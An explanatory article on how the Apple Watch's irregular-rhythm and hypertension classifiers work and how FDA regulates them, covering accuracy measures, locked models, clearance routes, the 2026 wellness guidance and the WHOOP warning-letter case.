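# AI health classifiers on the Apple Watch: medical device clearance and over-the-air model updates

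## How a watch classifier works and what clearance means

The Apple Watch records its wearer's pulse and movement through the day. Since 2018 Apple has offered software that checks these recordings for signs of disease and warns the wearer when it finds them. One early feature detects signs of an irregular heart rhythm, and another, released in September 2025, detects signs of high blood pressure. Each feature relies on a classifier, which is software that assigns sensor data to a category, such as "suggestive of hypertension."

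In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A health classifier on the watch therefore usually needs FDA clearance before Apple can offer it to American users. Clearance applies to one product, as its maker described and tested it. A later software update can change the classifier's model, and a new watch or operating system can change the data the model receives. How much those changes matter depends on how the classifier turns pulse data into a warning.

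### What the watch records

The rhythm and blood pressure features both use photoplethysmography (PPG), which measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much returns. Innolitics' *Atrial Fibrillation History Feature*, a consultancy's copy of a 2022 FDA clearance, describes how green LEDs on the back of the watch light the wrist while light-sensitive photodiodes detect changes in the amount of blood flowing beneath. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, which briefly raises the blood volume under the sensor. The time between rises is the beat-to-beat interval.

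Besides timing, the signal carries information about how the blood vessels respond to each beat. In its validation paper for the hypertension feature, Apple (2025) describes an algorithm based on this vessel response.

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard hospital ECG has twelve "leads", each a view of that activity between two points on the body. The watch's ECG app, which is for people aged 22 or older, produces a trace that Apple (2026) describes as similar to a single-lead ECG. The wearer has to start the recording and keep a finger of the other hand on the watch's crown, which completes a circuit across the chest. PPG requires no action from the wearer, so it suits a feature that runs in the background for months. However, it shows only the pulse at the wrist, and an irregular pulse can have causes other than the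 disease in question.

Movement distorts PPG readings. When the arm swings, the sensor shifts against the skin and blood moves in the wrist independently of the heartbeat, so the returning light can vary in ways that look like pulses. For this reason, the rhythm feature captures data only when the wearer is still, and the hypertension feature checks the accelerometer, the watch's motion sensor. FDA's documents call this kind of sampling "opportunistic", meaning that the software takes usable data when they are available. A wearer may therefore get no warning because the software collected too little usable data.

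Recording more often doesn't remove the limit. Apple says the Series 12 watch, on sale since September 2026, reads heart rate every five seconds all day, but the 2025 hypertension classifier uses one minute of PPG about every two hours, and only if the wearer is sitting still.

### From irregular beats to a warning

Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature (IRNF) checks for atrial fibrillation (AFib), an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The wearer turns it on once and can't take a reading on demand.

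The watch first turns a stretch of PPG into a tachogram, a short series of the intervals between successive heartbeats. A steady heart gives intervals of similar length, while AFib makes them vary without a pattern. A classifier then scores the tachogram and labels it irregular if the score passes a threshold. Innolitics' *IRNF App*, a copy of the 2021 clearance, identifies this classifier as a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along its input to detect local patterns wherever they occur. Apple developed it with more than three million pulse recordings from over 2,500 people.

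A second algorithm, the confirmation cycle, triggers a notification only when a set number of sequential tachograms are irregular within a set period. The watch then notifies the wearer, encourages them to seek medical care, and sends the notification to the Health app on the iPhone, where the wearer can see the time of each tachogram that contributed.

The second stage reduces false warnings, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels one in a hundred tachograms from healthy people as irregular, and the watch collects ten a day. If every irregular tachogram set off a warning, a healthy wearer would get a false one about every ten days. If a warning required three in a row and the errors were independent, the chance that all three in any given run were wrong would be one in a million. The actual reduction is smaller because errors are not independent. A wearer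 with frequent extra beats, which are often harmless, may produce one irregular tachogram after another. Requiring confirmation also makes the watch miss some AFib, because a short episode can end before the watch has collected enough tachograms to confirm it.

### From the pulse wave to a hypertension warning

High blood pressure is harder to detect in the pulse than an irregular rhythm, so Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature (HTNF) relies on patterns in the PPG signal that a neural network learned from a very large number of recordings. HTNF does not measure blood pressure or show the wearer a reading, and it does not need to be calibrated against a cuff.

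The input is a 60-second segment of PPG, which the watch collects about every two hours. This gives at most 12 segments a day and 360 a month, before the software discards any for movement or sleep.

A deep network on the watch converts each segment into a set of numbers that describe it. Apple trained this network by self-supervision, which needs no labels because the training task comes from the signal itself (for instance, recovering a hidden stretch of a recording from the parts around it). The training data came from over 86,000 participants in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, according to the summary of Apple's submission that FDA (2025) published. The data included no blood pressure readings or hypertension diagnoses, so the network learned what pulse signals look like and how they differ, but not which ones come from people with hypertension.

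That knowledge comes from the next stage, a linear model. It multiplies each of the network's numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a hypertension risk score. To find the weights, Apple needed labelled data, meaning PPG from people who had also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. Labelled data are harder to collect because every participant has to take readings on a schedule, whereas anyone who wears a watch in a study can supply unlabelled PPG. Training the network on the large unlabelled set first means that the small labelled set can be used for the much simpler task of fitting the linear model.

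The published sizes of the labelled set differ slightly. FDA reports over 9,800 participants, while the groups in Apple's paper add up to 9,330. The gap may exist because FDA's document describes four groups (one for training, one for adjusting the model and choosing thresholds, and two for testing) and Apple's paper describes only three. By either count, the labelled set is roughly a ninth the size of the unlabelled one.

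The last stage runs on the phone. It drops scores from sleep, because Apple trained the model on waking data, then averages the remaining scores over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the average is over a threshold. The 30-day windows do not overlap, so scores from a window that produced no warning do not count toward the next average.

The two features combine evidence differently because the conditions differ. AFib can come and go, so IRNF checks for a run of irregular tachograms close together. Hypertension is chronic, but blood pressure varies throughout the day, so HTNF gives little weight to any single minute and relies on the monthly average.

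### Counting right and wrong warnings

Both features give a yes-or-no answer, and judging them requires comparing that answer with a trusted reference. For HTNF, the reference was a home blood pressure cuff. Apple reported how many participants with and without hypertension the feature classified correctly, and the other counts below come from subtraction.

| | Hypertension by cuff | No hypertension by cuff | Total |
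|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by HTNF | 241 | 99 | 340 |
| Not flagged | 344 | 1,179 | 1,523 |
| Total | 585 | 1,278 | 1,863 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the feature flags (241 of 585, or 41.2%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag (1,179 of 1,278, or 92.3%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition (241 of 340, or 70.9%).

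A higher threshold for the average score would produce fewer false warnings (higher specificity) but miss more people with hypertension (lower sensitivity). Apple chose a threshold that gives high specificity. A background feature on a mass-market watch reaches many healthy people, so even a small rate of false warnings would send many of them to the doctor unnecessarily.

PPV, by contrast, depends on how common the condition is among the people who use the feature. In Apple's study, 31.4% of the participants in the table had hypertension. If the same classifier were used in a group where only 10% had it, then of every 1,000 people, it would correctly flag about 41 of the 100 with hypertension and wrongly flag about 70 of the 900 without it. PPV would fall to about 37%. The effect is stronger for rare diseases. According to FDA's document on HTNF, Viz HCM, a hospital classifier for an uncommon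 thickening of the heart muscle, has a specificity of 99.1%, which is higher than HTNF's, but its PPV is only 13.7% at a prevalence of two in a thousand.

The table also shows that not receiving a notification is only weak evidence that a wearer does not have hypertension. Of the 1,523 people whom HTNF did not flag, 344 (23%) had hypertension, compared with 31% of the whole group. This is why the feature's FDA-cleared indications state that the absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension.

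### Locked and learning models

These figures all describe a model with one set of parameters, the weights and thresholds that training produced. In a locked model, the parameters stay fixed until the maker releases a new version. Apple locked HTNF when development was complete, ran it on a final test set kept apart from training, and then validated it in a separate study. IRNF is also locked. Its 2023 clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, requires Apple to train, tune and lock any modified algorithm before releasing it.

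A locked model always turns PPG into an answer by the same rule, but it can still give the same wearer different answers in different months because its PPG input changes.

A continuously learning model changes its own parameters during use as new data arrive. After an HTNF warning, Apple's Health app helps the wearer log cuff readings, and a version of the HTNF that learned continuously could use those readings to adjust its weights. This might improve its accuracy, but it could also reduce it, because the people most likely to log readings would be those it had already flagged, and it would get little data on the cases it missed. If each watch learned from its own wearer, the models would soon differ from watch to watch, and a study done before release would no longer describe any model in use.

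When a model is locked, a regulator knows which version the evidence applies to. Locking doesn't guarantee that the model will perform as well with a newer sensor or among wearers unlike the people in the study.

### Device classes and routes to market

FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, carry the least risk. They must meet general controls, which require the maker to register with FDA, list the device, follow good manufacturing practice, and label the product truthfully. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, such as a clinical test of the algorithm. Class III devices, such as implanted pacemakers, carry the highest risk and generally need premarket approval. The watch's ECG, heart rhythm and hypertension features are all in class II.

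A maker can take one of three main routes through this system. Most class II devices reach the market by 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies FDA before marketing and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. HTNF took this route. FDA received Apple's submission on 21 February 2025 and cleared the feature on 11 September. 510k Database's *K250507 Hypertension Notification Feature (HTNF)* (2026) lists the interval as 202 days.

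De Novo classification is for new low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. When FDA grants a request, it creates a new device type, and later products of that type can use the 510(k) route. FDA created one for Apple's ECG app in 2018 and wrote the classification into its regulations more than three years later. According to Citeline's *FDA Codifies Down-Classification For Devices Such As The Apple Watch ECG App*, this let other makers of ECG software continue to use the less burdensome 510(k) route.

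Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The maker of a class III device has to show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective, and can't rely on similarity to an earlier product. HTNF did not take this route, so FDA has "cleared" it, not "approved" it, though news reports often confuse the two words. Learned classifiers almost always go through the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that FDA authorised between April and June 2026, of which 84 had 510(k) clearance and two had De Novo grants.

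Clearance permits the sale of the device for the uses stated in the submission. HTNF is cleared for over-the-counter use by adults aged 22 and over who have not been diagnosed with hypertension and are not pregnant. FDA's *TPLC*, the agency's record for this type of device, defines it as software meant "to suggest the likelihood of hypertension for further referral or diagnostic follow-up", so diagnosis is still left to a doctor. The clearance letter states that FDA's finding does not mean the device meets every other legal requirement. It also requires a new submission for any design change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the change falls within a plan that FDA has authorised in advance.

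Formally, the device is the software alone. Apple's submission treats the watch as "a general purpose computing platform" that supplies the data. But a new watch can still need further clearance. When Apple launched the Series 12 and Ultra 4 in September 2026, with new optical sensors in the Series 12, it told Canadian customers that hypertension notifications would be missing from both at first because further regulatory clearances for those models were in process. MacRumors' *Upgrading to Apple Watch Series 12 Could Cost You Hypertension Notifications* (2026) found a similar notice, which named no country, on Apple's page of available features. A customer who bought the newer watch could therefore lose, for a while, a medical feature that the older one had. Canada has its own regulator, so the Canadian notice doesn't show how FDA views the new watches.

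### Apple's submissions to FDA

Apple has submitted its watch features to FDA one at a time, and some of them more than once. The dates and numbers below come from RegDataLab's *Apple, Inc*, a listing of FDA records. Numbers that begin with DEN identify De Novo requests, and those that begin with K identify 510(k) submissions.

| FDA decision | Watch feature | Submission | What the software does |
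|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2018 | ECG app | DEN180044 | Records and classifies a single-lead ECG |
| 11 September 2018 | IRNF | DEN180042 | Warns of possible AFib |
| 8 October 2020 | ECG app, later submission | K201525 | As above |
| 22 October 2021 | IRNF 2.0 | K212516 | Warns of possible AFib, with a convolutional network |
| 3 June 2022 | AFib History | K213971 | Estimates time spent in AFib, for people with a diagnosis |
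| 21 July 2023 | IRNF 2.0, with a plan for future changes | K231173 | As in 2021 |
| 13 September 2024 | Sleep Apnea Notification Feature | K240929 | Warns of possible sleep apnea |
| 11 September 2025 | HTNF | K250507 | Warns of possible hypertension |

Three of the eight rows are for IRNF. The 2023 submission covered software identical to the 2021 version and added only the plan for future changes.

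510k Database's *Apple, Inc* lists 12 Apple submissions since 2018, four more than the table. The additional four are a hearing aid feature (DEN230081), two submissions for a prism correction feature for eyesight (K242058 and K250143), and the Medical Imaging Calibration Feature (K253582), which FDA cleared on 1 April 2026. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record classes the calibration feature as software for radiology displays, so it is unrelated to the watch. 510k Database also counts nine of the 12 submissions as cleared and three as "denied". The "denied" label is almost certainly a mistake, because nine of the submissions are 510(k)s and three are De Novo requests, and RegDataLab lists a decision date for each of those three among Apple's clearances.

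The count of twelve is from May 2026, and more may have followed. In August, Christoffel (2026) reported in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* that the FDA was reviewing an upgrade to the hypertension notifications, less than a year after clearing the original.

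## Deciding whether a classifier is a medical device

Apple's submissions to FDA leave out much of what the watch does with pulse data. The Vitals app, for instance, uses the same optical sensor as IRNF and HTNF and compares overnight measurements with the wearer's baseline. Apple (2026) labels the app as for wellness purposes only.

A developer deciding whether a classifier needs review first checks whether it meets the legal definition of a device, then whether either of two software exclusions applies. If neither does, the developer checks whether FDA has chosen not to enforce device requirements for that kind of product.

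### The definition and intended use

Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. An article also counts if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition doesn't mention accuracy, sensors or machine learning. An AFib classifier is therefore a device even if it performs badly, and high accuracy doesn't make a step counter one.

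Most disputes are about the word "intended". In *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter to a maker of fitness bands, FDA bases intended use on the objective intent of the people responsible for a product's labelling. FDA can infer that intent from what they say about the product, its design, and the circumstances in which they distribute it, so a disclaimer is only one piece of evidence.

A learned classifier's design includes the labels in its training data. Apple fitted HTNF's linear model to separate people with hypertension from people without it, so it would be hard to argue that the model has any other purpose.

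### Software for a healthy lifestyle

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. FDA's guidance on low-risk wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026), gives the example of software that records workouts and daily energy use so that people can maintain "good cardiovascular health". This claim is about the heart and blood vessels but not about any disease, so the software isn't a device. If the maker claimed that the software could detect heart disease, the exclusion would no longer apply.

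FDA also declines to enforce the device rules for some products that the exclusion doesn't cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026), software that encourages healthy living, with no link to disease, falls outside the legal definition of a device. Hardware with the same purpose may be a device, as may any product that links healthy habits to a lower risk of chronic disease, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if the product is low risk. An enforcement policy protects makers less than an exclusion does, because FDA can change the policy by itself, but only Congress can change the statute.

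### Why the decision-support exclusion does not help

The Cures Act also excluded some "clinical decision support", meaning software that helps health professionals choose tests or treatments. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces FDA's guidance on this exclusion, which the agency issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January with a minor correction. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these criteria:

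- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor system.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a recorded diagnosis or a lab result.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

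A watch classifier fails the first criterion because its input is sensor data. FDA uses "signal" for what a sensor system measures from the body for a medical purpose, and "pattern" for multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. One of the agency's examples, which is very close to IRNF, is software that takes five successive intervals between heartbeats from a Holter monitor (a portable ECG recorder), identifies a possible rhythm irregularity and recommends follow-up testing. FDA's guidance classes this software as a device. The tachograms that IRNF analyzes are the same kind of series, taken from the pulse. The guidance also classes software that diagnoses AFib from those five intervals as a device, so reporting only a possible irregularity doesn't change the classification.

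Sampling less often may help software pass the first criterion, because FDA accepts that there is a continuum between a single measurement and a continuous one. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but glucose readings every 30 minutes form a pattern, and so do hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen. FDA also considers software that uses daily readings from a wearable to predict hospital admission for heart failure to be a device, but only because of the output and the urgency of the decision, which suggests that daily values may pass the first criterion. HTNF samples every two hours, which is between hourly and daily. That interval probably doesn't help it pass, because each sample is a 60-second waveform, and FDA's first example of a pattern is an ECG waveform.

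The third criterion is another obstacle, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals and the watch advises its wearer. FDA holds that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and adds on its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page that its existing digital health policies still apply to such software. Apple could send every warning to a doctor instead, but the classifier would still be analysing a sensor signal.

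If software does not meet these criteria for exclusion, whether it is a device still depends on its intended use. Activity monitors, for example, analyse body signals, but FDA does not count them as devices if their makers don't intend or market them for a medical purpose.

### What a wellness wearable may show

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced the wellness and decision-support guidances at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026. MedTech Dive reported that the agency issued both without prior notice or a public comment period. The wellness guidance made the larger change for wearables. FDA had previously treated products that measure blood pressure as medical devices because blood pressure is linked to hypertension. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the new policy as a departure from that position.

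A non-invasive wearable may now estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) without FDA review if the maker intends the output solely for wellness and the product meets certain other conditions.

| Part of the product | Within the wellness policy | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Non-invasive, such as an optical sensor | Pierces the skin, sits inside the body, or carries risks such as laser burns |
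| Values | Numbers, ranges, trends and baselines | Numbers that mimic clinical values without validation |
| Context | Sleep, activity, stress or recovery | Diagnostic thresholds, or guidance on treatment |
| Alerts | A notice that seeing a health professional may be helpful | An alert that names a disease, calls a reading abnormal, or helps to manage a condition over time |
| Claims | General health and fitness | Screening, diagnosis or monitoring of a disease; clinical accuracy; replacing a cleared device |

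Under the rule on alerts, a watch could notify its wearer that recent readings were outside the range suitable for wellness use and that a check-up may be helpful. The notification could not mention "possible hypertension" or give the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose it.

The FDA webinar *Refresh on General Wellness* (Roberts and Deoras, 2026) explained that makers may still name a disease in one kind of claim. A maker can say that its product promotes physical activity, which may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure as part of a healthy lifestyle. This claim is about exercise and does not indicate whether the wearer has high blood pressure.

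The sensor rule can exclude a product even if its claims are acceptable. One of FDA's examples is a wearable that estimates blood glucose to show how the body responds to food, with a warning that people with diabetes or prediabetes should not use it. FDA accepts this as a wellness purpose, but the product isn't low risk because its sensor uses microneedles that pierce the outer skin. An optical sensor that tracks lactate and haemoglobin for elite athletes, another of FDA's examples, qualifies if the maker has validated the values.

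A company that shows blood pressure in the usual clinical units needs evidence, from its own tests or published research, that the numbers reflect clinical values. But it loses the exemption if it advertises clinical accuracy. For exempt products, FDA doesn't check the evidence before sale, and it doesn't intend to enforce its rules on manufacturing quality or on reporting injuries and malfunctions. The agency states that being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

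### The WHOOP case

In May 2025 WHOOP, which sells a fitness band without a screen, introduced Blood Pressure Insights. The feature used heart rate and blood flow during sleep to give a daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure (the pressure in the arteries during and between heartbeats). Users calibrated it with a reading from an ordinary cuff, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that WHOOP said it had trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

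FDA met WHOOP twice that month. In a letter of 2 June, WHOOP argued that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software applied. The company's blog post carried a disclaimer that the feature was not a medical device. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, also pointed out that FDA allowed similar heart rate and respiratory features as wellness products, according to Fitt Insider's *WHOOP, FDA Clash Over Wellness Wearables* (2025).

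FDA disagreed and sent the warning letter on 14 July. It argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", whatever the label says. The agency had already cleared blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention diagnosing either condition, and it saw the same intended use in WHOOP's feature. It also cited the feature's design, which showed each day's range and midpoint on a gauge coloured green, yellow and orange to mark a target range, and WHOOP's website, which advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights". FDA wrote that the disclaimers did not outweigh this evidence and that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

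FDA also wrote in the letter that it would not have considered the feature low risk even if WHOOP's purpose had been wellness. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone who has hypertension. If their doctor then measured a high value, the two of them might attribute it to "white coat" hypertension, a rise in blood pressure caused by being in a clinic. Treatment could then come late or not at all. FDA listed stroke, heart attack and kidney failure among the possible results.

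WHOOP accused FDA of "overstepping its authority" (Newsio, *Whoop says FDA is ‘overstepping its authority’*, 2025). In August the company said it would not disable the blood pressure feature (Bloomberg Law, *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025). In *Blood Pressure Rising*, the lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called FDA's warning letter aggressive, and noted that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy had told Congress weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

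The January 2026 guidance then gave WHOOP most of what it wanted. One of its new examples is a wrist-worn activity and recovery product that reports sleep and uses PPG to measure pulse rate and blood pressure. FDA treats this as a low-risk wellness product if the maker has validated the blood pressure values and makes no claim that implies medical use. WHOOP's feature is close to this example. The statute had not changed since July, so the reversal came entirely from how FDA interpreted it and chose to enforce it.

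FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), cites the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling, but does not list those changes. A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the changes included new boundaries on the dial, so that users would not think the feature was classifying their blood pressure clinically.

In the letter, FDA says that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified". FDA does not concede that the feature was never a device, and it makes no finding about accuracy. The letter does not cover WHOOP's other products and features, or any later modification of this one. If WHOOP remotely updated the feature to redraw the dial around the thresholds that doctors use, the letter would not cover the new version, even if the underlying model had not changed.

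### Four outputs from one pulse signal

The same stream of PPG can support very different products. The table sorts four of them by FDA's current policy.

| Output | FDA review before sale? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure estimate for wellness | No, if it meets the conditions | No medical claim, and validated values |
| "Possible hypertension" alert | Yes | Screens for a named disease |
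| Apple's readiness score | No, as Apple describes it | Advice about exertion and rest |
| General chatbot reading exported data | Unsettled; unlikely at present | Depends on what its maker offers it for |

A company can also choose FDA review for a blood pressure estimate. In October 2026, *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, 2026) reported the clearance of a ring that needs neither an inflating cuff nor manual calibration. Shoppers can therefore find blood pressure estimates on both reviewed and unreviewed products. *Blood pressure tech floods the market after FDA relaxes wearables oversight* (Aguilar, 2026) reported that companies had quickly taken the route without review, with Oura and Samsung among those using the new policy by May 2026.

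The hypertension alert needs review, even though it shows no blood pressure reading, because it names a disease and is meant to find people who may have it. A developer might try to avoid review by keeping the classifier and replacing the message with a neutral suggestion to see a doctor. FDA's guidance has no example of this. The new wording might satisfy the rules on alerts, but the agency also considers design. A model trained on hypertension labels, with a threshold chosen to identify people with hypertension, is strong evidence that the developer intends to screen for it.

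Apple's readiness score, introduced with the Series 12 and Ultra 4 in September 2026, is a number from 0 to 10 based on recent activity, vitals and sleep, shown with one of four recommendations: Recover, Pace Yourself, Ready or Go For It. Apple developed the algorithm with data from the Apple Heart and Movement Study, as it did HTNF's network, but the shared data don't affect the score's legal status. Apple presents the score in *What's new in watchOS 27* as a guide to when to push yourself and when to rest, which fits the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software.

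Health Age, which Apple announced on the same day for a later release, comes closer to being a medical device. It shows how a user's measurements compare with their chronological age, and users can add laboratory results such as A1c, a blood test that doctors use to diagnose diabetes. The comparison with age still looks like a general wellness output, but a statement that the result suggested diabetes would not be one.

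The chatbot is the hardest to classify. Suppose a wearer exports a month of heart rate readings, gives them to a general chatbot and asks whether anything looks wrong. The decision-support exclusion doesn't apply, because the wearer isn't a health professional and the readings form a pattern. The lifestyle exclusion doesn't cover an answer that mentions AFib. But these exclusions matter only if the chatbot would otherwise be a device, and a company that offers a chatbot for every kind of question has not obviously intended it to diagnose heart disease. The case for calling it a device would be much stronger if the company advertised a mode that checks watch data for AFib.

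Many products will fall between those two cases, such as a chatbot whose maker invites users to connect their health records but says its answers are only information. A disclaimer may not be enough, since FDA cited real users' behaviour when it dismissed WHOOP's. The Congressional Research Service notes that the wellness guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products and leaves questions about generative AI open. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Makary seems to have little interest in policing general chatbots. In an interview quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), he said that if something simply provides information, as ChatGPT or Google does, "we're not going to outrun that lion", but that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. His remarks are not binding, and a later commissioner could take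 a different view.

### Whether the line should follow claims or risk

A wrong blood pressure reading can do the same harm whether or not the device is labeled a wellness product. If a band shows a normal reading to someone with untreated hypertension, they may put off seeing a doctor. This is the main objection to FDA's policy, and the agency itself made the argument against WHOOP in 2025.

The policy can also give makers a reason to claim less. Apple had to test HTNF in a clinical study, so the public knows that it misses more than half of the people with hypertension. A company that shows a daily estimate and leaves the wearer to interpret it needs some validation, but it doesn't have to submit the results to FDA before sale. Yet Henry writes in *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*, an article for the American Medical Association, that data from wellness products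 increasingly reach the exam room. RAPS's *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* cites two recent papers in the medical journal JAMA that suggest closer oversight may be needed.

FDA draws the line where it does partly because the law limits its authority. Congress defined devices by intended use, and in 2016 it removed healthy-lifestyle software from the definition, so FDA cannot require clearance for a readiness score merely because a bad one might mislead people.

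The agency also considers risk, as the microneedle example shows, but most of its low-risk test concerns physical dangers such as burns, infection and implants. It treats wrong information differently. In its example of workout software, FDA acknowledges that inaccuracy is a risk but concludes that the technology does not endanger users if it makes no claim about disease. FDA seems to reason that claims affect what people do with a number. A wrong reading may lead someone to change their training if they take it as a fitness statistic, or their medication if they take it as a medical result.

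Regulators also have to weigh the burden of review. Duke Engineering's *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* describes the change as an attempt to promote innovation and reduce unnecessary regulatory burden. If every output that could mislead someone needed clearance, the FDA would have to examine sleep scores and step counts too.

These reasons are convincing for the readiness score, where a typical mistake leads the wearer to skip a run or train hard on a tired day. They are weaker for blood pressure, because many people know roughly what a normal reading is, and FDA had already found WHOOP users monitoring their hypertension despite the disclaimer. The agency has not explained why the danger of false reassurance ruled out low-risk status in July 2025 but not six months later. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) attributes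 the change to a shift in what the agency considers "low risk". The new guidance even keeps a sentence that FDA had used against WHOOP, which advises makers to consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type, as it still does with blood pressure monitors. Requiring validated values reduces the danger, but requiring companies to publish their validation results would be a stronger safeguard.

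Some companies, by contrast, want fewer features to require clearance. Oura, which makes a smart ring, has proposed a "digital health screener" category for low-risk features, which would be exempt from clearance, according to *‘Wellness’ feels like it’s losing all meaning in health tech*. Its chief executive, Tom Hale, argues that wearables don't fit a system divided into wellness products and medical devices. Depending on how Congress defined "low-risk", the category could include disease alerts like HTNF, and companies could then sell them before FDA had checked how many cases they miss.

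## Choosing between a new classification and a predicate

Any device of a type that was not on sale before 28 May 1976, the date of the Medical Device Amendments, automatically falls into class III, the strictest class, whatever its risk. A new kind of health classifier therefore needs premarket approval unless FDA moves it to a lower class. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software* (2022), the order that wrote IRNF's class into FDA's regulations, describes the two usual ways out of class III: a 510(k) based on a predicate, or De Novo classification.

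A maker therefore looks for a predicate first. If there is none, it can request De Novo classification directly, which Congress has allowed since 2012. Under the older procedure, from 1997, a maker could request De Novo only after FDA rejected its 510(k). A maker whose 510(k) fails can still do this, but it will have lost the time spent on the first review.

### The two grants of September 2018

Apple requested De Novo classification directly for its first two heart features, the ECG app and IRNF. FDA granted both requests on 11 September 2018, the day before Apple unveiled the Series 4 watch. Consumers could already record an ECG, and a MobiHealthNews article excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Discusses FDA Approval of Apple Watch ECG Monitoring Capability* called Apple's claim to be first "questionable".

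FDA took a new approach by creating two classes for over-the-counter heart software that runs on general-purpose hardware. Gottlieb (2018), then FDA commissioner, explained in *FDA Budget Matters* that the agency already reviewed medical apps without reviewing the phones they ran on. Phones had no built-in ECG sensor, but the new watch did. FDA decided that it could also leave a general-purpose sensor out of the review.

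Each grant came with special controls. Both sets require a clinical test, a hazard analysis and documentation of the algorithm, including its inputs and outputs. Makers must also show that people can use the software from its labelling alone, interpret the result and know when to seek medical care. The labelling must summarise the clinical test and describe situations in which the software may perform worse than expected.

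The remaining controls depend on the sensor. The grant letter for the ECG app, which FDA (2018) later released, requires evidence that the software can obtain a trace good enough to analyse. The maker must also report sensitivity together with either specificity or PPV, and test the algorithm on recordings that experts have already classified. For IRNF's class, FDA (2018) requires evidence that the software can recognise an adequate PPG signal, but does not prescribe measures of accuracy. According to the De Novo summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, the feature's clinical study missed its main goal, but FDA granted the request because it found the other results supportive.

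Neither feature is for people under 22. US law counts device patients as paediatric until their 22nd birthday, and Apple did not use data from younger people to support IRNF.

IRNF is also not for people who already have an AFib diagnosis. FDA's grant letter does not explain this limit, but it lists the risk that users might stop or change treatment for a chronic heart condition because they misread the output or relied on it too much. Someone taking medication for AFib could easily interpret a month without notifications as a sign that they no longer needed it. The ECG app is also not for people previously diagnosed with AFib, according to Innolitics' copy of its De Novo summary. About half the participants in the app's clinical study had AFib, so the reason for the limit is not that the algorithm can't recognise the rhythm.

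### Short reviews after long contact

FDA's formal review took 33 days for the IRNF request, received on 9 August, and 28 days for the ECG request, received on 14 August. The law gives FDA 120 days. That year, the agency aimed to decide half of all De Novo requests within 150 "FDA days", which exclude time spent waiting for the applicant.

Much of the work came before those dates. In its ECG request, Apple mentions four pre-submissions, in which a company asks FDA for feedback before formally applying. Apple attached the meeting minutes and indicated where the request responded to FDA's comments, but FDA redacted the details before releasing the file. Apple's consultants filed the request under another submitter's name. On 6 September, five days before the grant, they asked FDA to change the submitter to Apple Inc. and the product's name to "ECG App".

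The evidence for IRNF was equally far along. Apple's heart study began in November 2017, and the company finished its report on the part that supported IRNF on 7 August 2018, two days before FDA received the request.

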